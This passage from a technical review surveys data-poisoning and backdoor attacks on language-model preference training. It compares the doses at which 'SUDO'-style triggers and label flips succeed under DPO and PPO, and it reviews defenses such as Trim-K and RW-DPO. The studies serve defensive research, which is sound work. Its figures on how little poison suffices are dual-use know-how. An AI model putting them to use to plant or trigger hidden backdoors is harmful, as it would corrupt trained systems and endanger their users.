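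The trigger's wording may matter too. "SUDO" stands out in a prompt, whereas a sentence asking for an honest answer blends in, and *PoisonBench* found that triggers that blend in often work much less well. But poisoning 2% of the comparisons was enough to teach Qwen3 1.7B to respond to the sentence through DPO. The larger models' reward models must also have learned something about it, because the backdoor survived PPO with a poisoned reward model and disappeared with a clean one. The wording could therefore have weakened the attack without being the main reason it failed.

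The test prompts also differed. Rando and Tramèr tested their policies on held-out Anthropic conversations, the same kind of prompts they used for PPO. Sanderson and colleagues tested on requests from the collection used for SFT, so they could have missed a backdoor that worked only on Anthropic-style conversations. The effect of poisoned DPO on the same comparisons did carry over to those requests, which makes a missed backdoor less likely but still possible for PPO. The studies also used different model families and training settings.

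The most useful experiment would repeat the "SUDO" attack with 5% of the preference data poisoned, using the original models and settings but clean SFT data, and several random seeds. This should be feasible because Rando and Tramèr have published their code. If the backdoor does not appear, SFT poison was necessary in their setup too, and the two studies agree. If it does appear, researchers could switch to the later study's SFT data, trigger, model and test prompts one at a time until the attack fails.

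Each run should also sample many answers to triggered prompts just before PPO and count how many are harmful. If backdoors fail mainly because the model gives too few harmful answers, that count should predict success better than whether the SFT data was poisoned. With equally poisoned reward models, a clean SFT model that answers harmfully 5% of the time should then be easier to backdoor than a poisoned one that does so 0.1% of the time.

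## Damage from flipped labels without a trigger

Labels flipped without a trigger conflict with honest labels on similar pairs, as annotators' mistakes do. The usual result is a general loss of quality. Researchers study this loss with 10% to 50% of labels flipped, a far larger share than most backdoor experiments poison.

Even before any attack, 20% to 40% of the labels in preference data are usually wrong, according to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), so randomly flipping a few percent of them changes little.

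### Policies trained on random flips

Gao and colleagues tested how flipped labels affect a trained policy. T5-Large wrote pairs of summaries or dialogue answers, and a much larger reward model, with 11 billion parameters, supplied the labels treated as correct. The researchers then flipped 5% to 50% of the labels and trained T5-Large on the pairs with DPO. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's answer scored higher than the SFT model's.

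Below 30% wrong labels, each additional 10 points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the SFT model on more than half of the prompts at 45% wrong labels, and fell below half only at 50%. These results come from five to ten runs per setting, more than in most poisoning studies. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites the 30-point loss without mentioning that it occurs only above 40% wrong labels.

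The DPO loss accounts for this shape. If all honest labels favor the better answer and an attacker flips a share f of them, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln((1 − f) / f). Dividing the margin by β gives the change in the policy's log-odds. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.5, so a policy that started out writing two answers equally often would end up as follows:

| Labels flipped | Policy writes the better answer |
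|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 40% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% |

Going from 10% to 20% costs 5 points, while going from 40% to 50% costs 19.

A more recent experiment found damage at lower doses. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped labels at random among 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs. A reward model compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

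| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

A 50% win rate here means the model did as well as one trained with DPO on unflipped labels, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiment it means the model did as well as one with no preference training. The 34.5% win rate therefore doesn't show that training on 30% flipped labels made the model worse than it was before.

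Two epochs of training stop well short of the perfect fit assumed in the earlier calculation. That calculation would predict almost no loss in this experiment, because β was only 0.01 and even a small margin would change the policy's odds enormously. At the start of DPO, every pair's gradient has the same weight, so random flips shrink the average gradient by a factor of 1 − 2f. Flipping 30% of the labels therefore leaves only 40% of the original gradient. This could explain the fairly steady decline, although the policy may also have memorized some of the wrong labels.

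The other methods in the table are designed to correct for wrong labels. Luo and colleagues gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. rDPO recovered most of the loss when 10% of labels were flipped, but only about a third at 30%. cDPO, which trains toward less certain labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. PLC-DPO and Luo and colleagues' own RW-DPO assess each pair separately, based on how the policy scores it, and neither performed worse as the flip rate rose.

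RW-DPO and PLC-DPO don't seem to succeed mainly by finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only 30–31% of the flips, along with 11–13% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO applied its corrections to flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both beat ordinary DPO even when no labels were flipped, so part of the benefit may come from gentler training.

Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can identify flips. Luo and colleagues proved that if flipped and honest labels are equally likely, even a detector that knows the true score gap errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^gap). That is 12% for a gap of 2, and 25% for a pair on which annotators agree 75% of the time.

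### Flips that depend on the pair

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, compared random flips with flips of the pairs that have the largest score gaps, at doses of 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on an artificial task in which the model continues the first four tokens of a short text. Each preference pair consists of the best and worst of eight continuations, scored by a rule that mostly rewards expressions of fear. The outcome is preference accuracy, the share of clean test pairs that the trained policy ranks correctly, which does not measure the text that the policy generates.

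Accuracy fell as the dose rose for every method under both attacks. Jian and Yang give the accuracies only as plotted curves, but their text compares the methods. rDPO did best against random flips. Against flips of large-gap pairs, Dr. DPO, which is designed for worst-case noise, did well at low doses, and Jian and Yang's TPO did best at high ones. TPO keeps the policy from becoming too confident in any label. When TPO is set to allow for up to 10% of labels being wrong, it trains the policy toward a margin of about 2.2 instead of pushing the margin ever higher. Jian and Yang tuned the settings of all the methods on clean validation data, which a developer might not have.

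*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on the length of the answers, using Pythia-2.8B and the Anthropic data, and gives exact accuracies for each dose.

| Dose | DPO, random flips | DPO, length-dependent flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
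| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Under ordinary DPO, length-dependent flips of 10% of the labels did more damage than random flips of 40%, and left the policy close to guessing. Dr. DPO held up at 10%, but its accuracy ended below 50%, meaning it ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly. Ordinary DPO's accuracy doesn't fall steadily as more labels are flipped, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance, but the gap between random and length-dependent flips at 10% is much larger.

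Flipped labels that share a property can teach the policy to use that property, much as Wang and colleagues' flips taught a reward model to favor long answers. Annotators' natural errors may have some of the same effect. Xu and colleagues argue that these errors depend on the content, for instance because long answers take more effort to judge. If so, experiments with random flips would understate the harm from careless annotation.

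Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between three kinds of error at the same rate, which seems to conflict with this. But besides random errors, they tested only errors that are most likely when two answers have nearly equal scores, and these need not favor a visible property such as length.

### How many labels an attacker needs in theory

Mathematical work on poisoning usually considers a more ambitious attacker, who wants the trained model to match one exact target policy. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, bound the number of pairs that such an attacker must add to a clean dataset. They assume that rewards and the log-odds between answers are linear functions of fixed text features. They also assume that the attacker knows the whole setup and can write a pair with any difference in features. For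 DPO, the attacker needs at least about

(λ / 0.28) × (D − tolerance)² − n

added pairs. Here n is the number of clean pairs, D is the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the starting model, and λ is the weight of an extra penalty on moving the parameters. The tolerance is how far from the target the attacker is willing to end up.

This lower bound falls as the clean dataset grows, and it is uninformative once n exceeds the first term. With λ = 1 and the 42,537 Anthropic pairs, D would have to exceed about 109 for the bound to require even one poisoned pair, although no feature vector is longer than 1. Nika and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect real targets to be far from the starting model.

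Their upper bound, a number of pairs that is certain to be enough, does grow with the dataset. It is about 1.1 added pairs for every clean one when β is 0.1, the starting model's parameters are zero, and the target's parameters have length 1 and lie a distance of 1 from the clean policy's. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* says this work shows that attackers need a number of pairs that grows linearly with the dataset. For DPO, only the upper bound grows that way, so a much smaller attack could still succeed.

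Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the starting model. This goes against the expectation that DPO needs less poison, probably because they assume that RLHF always finds the best policy for its reward model, and so always has harmful answers to reinforce.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyzes an attacker who can only flip existing labels, again with log-linear policies. Each flip shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, whatever the policy's current parameters. To make training end at the target, the attacker has to find flips whose shifts cancel the gradient that the clean data produce there. If that gradient has length g, summed over all pairs, the attack needs at least

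g / (2β)

flips. The bound is high when the clean data strongly oppose the target.

For example, suppose the dataset contains only one kind of pair, with features as far apart as the theory allows, and 75% of the labels favor answer A. If we ignore the penalty on moving the parameters, an attacker must flip at least 25% of the labels to make the policy indifferent between the two answers. Flipping only labels that favor A achieves this minimum, while flipping labels at random takes 50%. Pathmanathan and colleagues found the same two-to-one ratio between random and selected flips in Mistral, though a single match could be a coincidence.

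Neither theory predicts the percentages in the language-model experiments, because a real language model's features change during training and the bounds depend on a target policy that those experiments don't specify. The tests in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* don't establish a threshold either. They used 50 and 401 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, and the researchers chose targets that 7 and 10 flips could reach, so the doses of 14% and 2.5% were part of the design. For an arbitrary target, there may be no set of flips that works.

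### What a defense can guarantee

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the fixed gradient shift to build a defense. The size of the shift depends on the two answers, not the label, so a developer can calculate it for every pair without knowing which labels an attacker flipped. Their Trim-K method deletes the K pairs that would cause the largest shifts if flipped and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

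Yang and colleagues prove that after any set of up to K label flips, the gradient stays within a calculable distance of the gradient from clean DPO. From this they derive a limit on how far the trained policy can move from the clean one. The guarantee requires a log-linear policy, parameters that stay within a bounded region during training, and a K at least as large as the true number of flips.

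The guarantee limits the damage, but the limit may be large. The version that a developer can calculate from the data includes the largest gradient shift that K flips could cause in ordinary DPO, so it is never tighter than the limit that holds without any defense. The case for trimming therefore depends on the experiments.

Those experiments used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 48,000 of them, or 30%. Yang and colleagues call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. When the flips hit the pairs with the largest possible shifts, Trim-K reduced the divergence from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018. This attack favors Trim-K, which deletes exactly those pairs. Against an attack aimed at a specific target policy, Trim-K with an added penalty on parameter movement reached 0.118, versus 0.130 for the penalty alone. When fewer labels were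 flipped, losing clean data could do more damage than the attack. The policies in these tests ranked candidate answers using fixed sentence features and did not generate text.

### Why noise tolerance does not carry over to triggers

A training method that tolerates random flips may still be easy to poison with a trigger. rDPO was the best method against random flips in Jian and Yang's experiments, but it gave almost no protection against triggered flips in *PoisonBench*. Similarly, reward models keep most of their accuracy with 30% random flips but reverse most triggered rankings after 212 "SUDO" pairs.

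This is because honest labels outnumber and counteract random flips, but the examples they cover don't contain a rare trigger. In Luo and colleagues' theory, DPO still learns the right direction under random flips if the features are distributed symmetrically, but a minority of flips tied to a feature can move it away from that direction. A trigger is an extreme example of such a feature. In their simulations, with flip rates from 10% to 40%, the average angle between the learned and true preferences was 0.38 radians for random flips and 0.59 for flips tied to an irrelevant feature. With all labels corrected, it was about 0.15 in both cases.

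Yang and colleagues' guarantee is also weak for a rare trigger. Their limit on the policy is the limit on the gradient divided by a measure of how strongly the data constrain the parameters. If only 0.5% of pairs contain the trigger, few pairs constrain how the policy responds to it. A rarer trigger lowers both the gradient limit and this measure, so a smaller dose does not necessarily tighten the limit on the policy. Trimming would also probably miss most of the poison. If "SUDO" pairs are no more likely than others to have large possible shifts, deleting 212 of the 42,537 Anthropic pairs would remove about one of the 212 poisoned ones.

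## Putting the studies on one scale

The table below shows the highest dose at which each attack failed and the lowest at which it changed a finished policy. Each dose is given as a share of the comparisons, followed by the approximate number of pairs. The table uses a study's own standard for success where it has one. "Or less" means smaller doses may work too, and a dash marks missing information.

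| Study | Method | Target behavior | Trigger | SFT data poisoned | Choice of pairs | Metric | Highest ineffective dose | Lowest effective dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Harmful answers on any topic | "SUDO" | Yes | Random | Clean reward score | 4% (1,701) | 5% (2,126) |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Harmful answers about murder | "SUDO" | Yes | One topic | Clean reward score | – | 3% (1,276) |
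| Dutta and colleagues | PPO | Harmful answers about violence | "SUDO" | Yes | One topic | Harm judged by GPT-4.1 | – | 1% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO | Harmful answers | A sentence | No | Random | Compliance judged by hand | 5% (2,126) | None found |
| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO | Harmful answers | A sentence | Yes | Random | Clean reward score | – | 5% or less (2,126) |
| Wang and colleagues | PPO | Longer answers | None | No | Similar safety scores, large length gaps | Share longer than the baseline's | 1% (3,300) | 3% (9,900) |
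| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Stanford data | Best-of-N | Praise or criticism of a name | None | Yes | Newly written | Share of top-ranked answers | – | 1.0% (3,500) |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | Best-of-N | Praise or criticism of a name | None | Yes | Newly written | Share of top-ranked answers | – | 4.6% (2,000) |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, two epochs | DPO | Harmful answers | "SUDO" | – | Random | GPT-4 score | 1% (425) | 4% (1,701) |
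| Pathmanathan and colleagues, five epochs | DPO | Harmful answers | "SUDO" | – | Highest clean margin | GPT-4 score | 0.1% (43) | 0.5% (212) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | Harmful answers | A sentence | No | Random | Compliance judged by hand | – | 1.5% or less (638) |
| *PoisonBench* | DPO | Mentions of a name | "What do you think?" | No | Rewritten answers | Share naming the target | 3% (4,800) in Yi-1.5-9B | 3% or less (4,800) in Qwen-1.5-14B |
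| Jian and Yang | DPO | Wrong answers about images | None | – | Pairs about the target images | Share of wrong answers | – | 2% or less (246) |

These attacks rank differently by percentage than by count. The general "SUDO" backdoor needed 5% of 42,537 pairs, or about 2,126. The length attack needed 3%, but its dataset had 330,000 pairs, so it took about 9,900 flips, more than four times as many. In the best-of-N attacks, the dataset with the lower percentage of poison also had more poisoned pairs.

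The scale should also account for training length, because training for five epochs exposes a policy to each poisoned pair five times. If we count exposures, meaning pairs multiplied by epochs, Pathmanathan and colleagues' two-epoch and five-epoch results for Llama 2 fall on nearly the same curve. With selected pairs, the GPT-4 scores rise from 1.79 at 86 exposures to 4.32 at 10,630, with only two small reversals among ten results. The 0.5% dose that worked after five epochs amounted to about 1,060 exposures. The 1% dose over two epochs amounted to only 850, which helps to explain why the 0.5% dose had a stronger effect with half as many pairs. Exposure counts fit the PPO results less well, since 3% poison over two epochs gave a weaker backdoor than 5% over one, despite more exposures.

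### Count or fraction

Whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs or a fixed fraction of the data matters greatly to a developer with a million comparisons. The "SUDO" attack would take 50,000 pairs if it needs 5% of the data, but the original 2,126 pairs, or 0.2%, would still be enough if it needs a fixed number.

The best evidence for a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text generally grew in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the researchers tested whether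 the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the models responded similarly.

Supervised fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Their fitted formula for the success rate is

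0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. The count hardly changes, while the share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

The learning rate made a much larger difference than the amount of clean data. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo was trained to switch to German after a trigger. Reaching a success rate above 80% took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at a learning rate one sixteenth as high. Preference studies that use different learning rates could therefore find different thresholds for the same attack.

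Preference data may not follow the fixed-count rule so closely. In the Llama experiment, the extra clean examples were harmless instructions, and the number of refusals always equaled the number of poisoned examples, so the data that taught the model to refuse did not grow with the dataset. In a harmlessness dataset, most additional clean pairs teach the model to refuse. Sanderson and colleagues found that such pairs can deactivate a backdoor even when none contains the trigger. Harmless instructions can also weaken a backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean training afterward brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

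A poisoned document also carries more information than a poisoned pair. The 250 documents contained roughly 160,000 tokens of gibberish, and the model learned to predict each one, while 250 flipped pairs give a reward model only 250 binary labels. So even if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough at each stage, that number may differ between stages.

The number of poisoned documents required also depends on the behavior. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 pretraining documents, ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed, to teach a 4B model to run an attacker's script when it encountered a rare string. After clean post-training, the model ran the script on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, it did so on 20%. Because they kept the corpus the same size, these runs don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned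 documents from the effect of their share of the corpus, but they do show that a few hundred documents are not enough for every backdoor.

Among the preference studies, Hillel and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their fraction, though they used KTO and a multiple-choice test. They suggest that the number matters because poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback pushes it in unrelated directions and so cannot cancel the effect. This explanation fits a rare trigger or an obscure topic, but not randomly flipped labels. Honest labels counteract random flips, so the fraction should matter in that case.

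Under PPO, whether the number or the fraction of poisoned examples matters more may depend on how the developer sets the length of training. Suppose the dataset contains 2,126 triggered prompts. A full epoch includes all of them, however many clean prompts there are. But if the developer trains on a fixed number of prompts, say 40,000, training includes about 2,000 triggered prompts when the dataset has 42,537 pairs and only 85 when it has a million. The effect on the reward model could then depend mainly on the number of poisoned examples, while the effect on the policy depends mainly on their fraction.

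No study found so far varies dataset size and the number of poisoned examples separately under PPO. Rando and Tramèr varied the amount of poisoned data within a single dataset, and so did *PoisonBench*.

The full Anthropic dataset, with 160,800 pairs, is large enough for a direct test. Researchers could put 2,000 poisoned pairs into sets of 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000, for doses of 20%, 5% and 1.25%. They could run PPO on each set twice, once for a full epoch and once for a fixed number of prompts. The 20% dose might need separate treatment, because the pretraining researchers found that poison was less efficient when it filled a large part of each batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that concentrated poison provides too few.

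### What the metrics can detect

Some of the differences between thresholds come from the metrics. The clean reward score, for example, has a different scale for every reward model. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned SFT and DPO with different triggers, the DPO trigger lowered the average score by 6.4 points. In the five contest models that Rando and colleagues trained, the triggers lowered the average by 7.6 to 14.9 points. The contest backdoors aren't necessarily stronger, since different reward models produced the scores.

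The Bradley–Terry formula puts gaps on a common scale by converting each one into a predicted human choice. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured a gap of 2.46 in Llama 2 with 0.5% selected poison, which means people should prefer the ordinary answer to the triggered one 92% of the time. A gap of 6.4 gives 99.8%, so the conversion hardly distinguishes between strong backdoors. The formula also applies to individual answers, and an average can hide large differences between them. A mean drop of 2 points could mean that every answer got slightly worse or that a fifth of them fell by 10 points.

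Success rates are easier to interpret, but they depend on what the researchers count as a success. Sanderson and colleagues count a nonsensical answer as a failed attack. If the trigger made a policy write only gibberish, the attack's success rate would be 0%, even though a clean reward model might score those answers very low.

The length attack also has an easier standard to meet than the harm attacks. With a 5% dose, Wang and colleagues lengthened the average answer by 22.5 tokens, or 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, based on the earlier estimates of 29 to 41 tokens for the standard deviation of answer length. We can put harm on a similar scale if we assume that each answer's tendency toward harm is normally distributed and that answers above a cutoff are harmful. Raising the harmful share from 1% to 50% then takes a shift of 2.3 standard deviations, about three to four times as large.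 The two attacks could therefore have different thresholds even if each poisoned pair moved the policy equally far.

Unpoisoned models rarely mention any given name, and *PoisonBench* used 8,552 test answers, so it can detect small effects. A behavior that appears in 1% of answers should turn up about 86 times in that test. In Rando and Tramèr's test of 224 prompts, it should turn up about twice, and with greedy decoding it might not appear at all.

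Allowing several attempts per prompt raises the reported success rate. Hu and colleagues found a rate of 1.4% with 32 attempts per prompt, which corresponds to about one success in 2,300 attempts if every prompt is equally vulnerable. Baumgärtner and colleagues' percentages also seem to describe the best of 32 answers.

Tests that ask a model to choose between given answers can also exaggerate the effect of poisoning. In Hillel and colleagues' "wag" experiment and in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, models learned to prefer the attacker's answers but wrote them much less often.

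### Thresholds and smooth curves

Rando and Tramèr describe a backdoor that emerges at 5%, while *PoisonBench* describes a log-linear curve on which even small doses have some effect. The same process could produce both results. Suppose, using invented numbers, the log-odds of a harmful answer rise linearly with the logarithm of the dose, from −3 at 1% to 0 at 5%.

| Dose | Harmful answers, sampled | Harmful answers, greedy decoding | Greedy decoding, if prompts vary |
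|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 28% | 0% | 17% |
| 4% | 40% | 0% | 34% |
| 5% | 50% | Tie | 50% |
| 10% | 78% | 100% | 90% |

The share of harmful answers rises steadily with sampling, but with greedy decoding it jumps from 0% to 100% at the 5% mark. The last column varies the log-odds across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the jump less abrupt. *Pick Your Poison* also used greedy decoding, yet many of its success rates fall between 0% and 100%.

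Rando and Tramèr's results look steeper than this illustration. Even at a 4% dose, both policies refused all eight triggered requests in the printed samples. A policy that complied with 34% of such requests would refuse all eight only about 4% of the time. PPO's growing push toward harmful answers, described earlier, could explain the extra steepness. Researchers could check by sampling many answers per prompt from the 3%, 4% and 5% policies.

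*PoisonBench*'s equation can also look like a threshold after a small correction. We can treat its fitted frequencies as odds, which have no upper limit and almost equal frequencies when a behavior is rare. For Llama-3-8B and Trump, converting the odds back to frequencies turns the impossible 189% at a 3% dose into 65%, and the 7,300% at a 5% dose into 99%. The corrected curve is S-shaped: it grows exponentially at first, rises quickly in the middle and then levels off. It would look exponential to researchers who tested only low doses, but like a threshold to those who only checked whether the behavior appeared in most answers.

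Even with the correction, the fit for Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla is too low by a factor of about ten at a 3% dose.

As the amount of poisoned data grows, the reward models change quickly at first and then level off, while the frequency of a name in the policy's answers rises slowly at first and then faster. Both patterns can occur in one pipeline, because changing a policy can take much more poisoned data than changing its reward model.

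Whether small doses have a small effect or none matters to users. At the 1% dose in the illustration, the policy would look safe under greedy decoding, but an attacker who sampled 32 answers to a triggered request would have a 79% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### How precise the thresholds are

Most of the thresholds come from testing a few widely spaced doses. The ranges for the length attack (1–3%) and for DPO with random pairs (1–4%) overlap almost completely, so the results can't show which attack needs the smaller share of poisoned data. The range for the general PPO backdoor (4–5%) is narrower, but each end depends on a single run per model size.

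Single runs are least reliable close to a threshold, where a small difference in training can change the outcome. In the German-switching experiments, the researchers usually trained two models for each number of poisoned examples. For some dataset sizes, they trained a third model at between 30 and 60 poisoned examples, partly because results varied more in that range.

Hu and colleagues' results varied widely between runs. With 0.1% poison and the rare-string trigger, the success rate after all training stages averaged 10.5% over three runs. One of these, the starting point for their tests of lower doses, reached 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. At lower doses, they ran each experiment once. Success rose from 0.8% at a dose of 0.01% to 1.4% at 0.0005%, a dose 20 times smaller. With about 1,000 test prompts, this is a difference between roughly 8 successes and 14, which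 sampling error alone could produce.

Results also vary with the choice of poisoned examples. *Pick Your Poison* reported in September 2026 that poison sets of equal size had success rates from 3% to 80%. The researchers had searched for the set that reached 80%, so chance alone would seldom produce so wide a range. But random sets also varied widely. In a smaller version of one experiment, they averaged 4% success, while the best of 1,500 reached 39%.

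These poison sets had only two to nine examples in the main experiments. The preference attacks used hundreds or thousands of pairs, so strong and weak examples should largely average out. If each pair contributed independently, the relative variation in a set's total effect would be about five times smaller with 212 pairs than with nine, and 15 times smaller with 2,126. Independence is doubtful, though. In one setting, the researchers built a set by repeatedly adding the example that helped most. Success was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four, but four copies of the best single example gave 0%.

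Training details can matter as much as the poison set. When the researchers doubled the amount of clean data and kept the same poisoned examples, the attack's success rate fell to 0% if every update used the whole dataset, but still reached as much as 71% in some runs that used small batches. This also suggests that a fixed number of poisoned examples is not always enough when the attack is close to its threshold.

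The single-run preference studies cannot show how much of this variation applies to them. Researchers could separate the effect of the chosen pairs from the randomness of training by repeating these studies with several random poison sets at each dose and training more than one model on each set.

### Small models and shared data

Almost all the policies in the table had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and many came from model families released in 2022 or 2023. The evidence on whether larger models need less poison is mixed. Rando and Tramèr found the same threshold at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the gibberish attack took the same number of documents at every size. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments with file paths as the trigger, success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, with the same amount of text and the same dose of poison.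 If larger models are also easier to change through preference data, thresholds from small models would overestimate how much poison larger ones need.

Success rates also vary between poison sets in at least one much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5. In fine-tuning runs from *Pick Your Poison* with two poisoned examples and 200 clean ones, random poisoned pairs succeeded 16% of the time on average, and a selected pair succeeded 72% of the time.

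The studies are also not fully independent of each other. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues and *PoisonBench* all poisoned comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, as did Baumgärtner and colleagues in half of their attacks. If these comparisons are unusually easy or hard to poison, most of the published thresholds share that bias.

Public datasets also fix the answers in advance. A developer who collects comparisons in rounds instead asks people to judge the current model's answers, so an attacker who stays for several rounds could reward each small step toward the target behavior. Rando and Tramèr suggest that repeated rounds would also help the developer, because people would mark down badly formed answers. Honest annotators would be less likely to correct a behavior triggered by "SUDO", since they would have no reason to type the word and so would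 not see the answers it produces.
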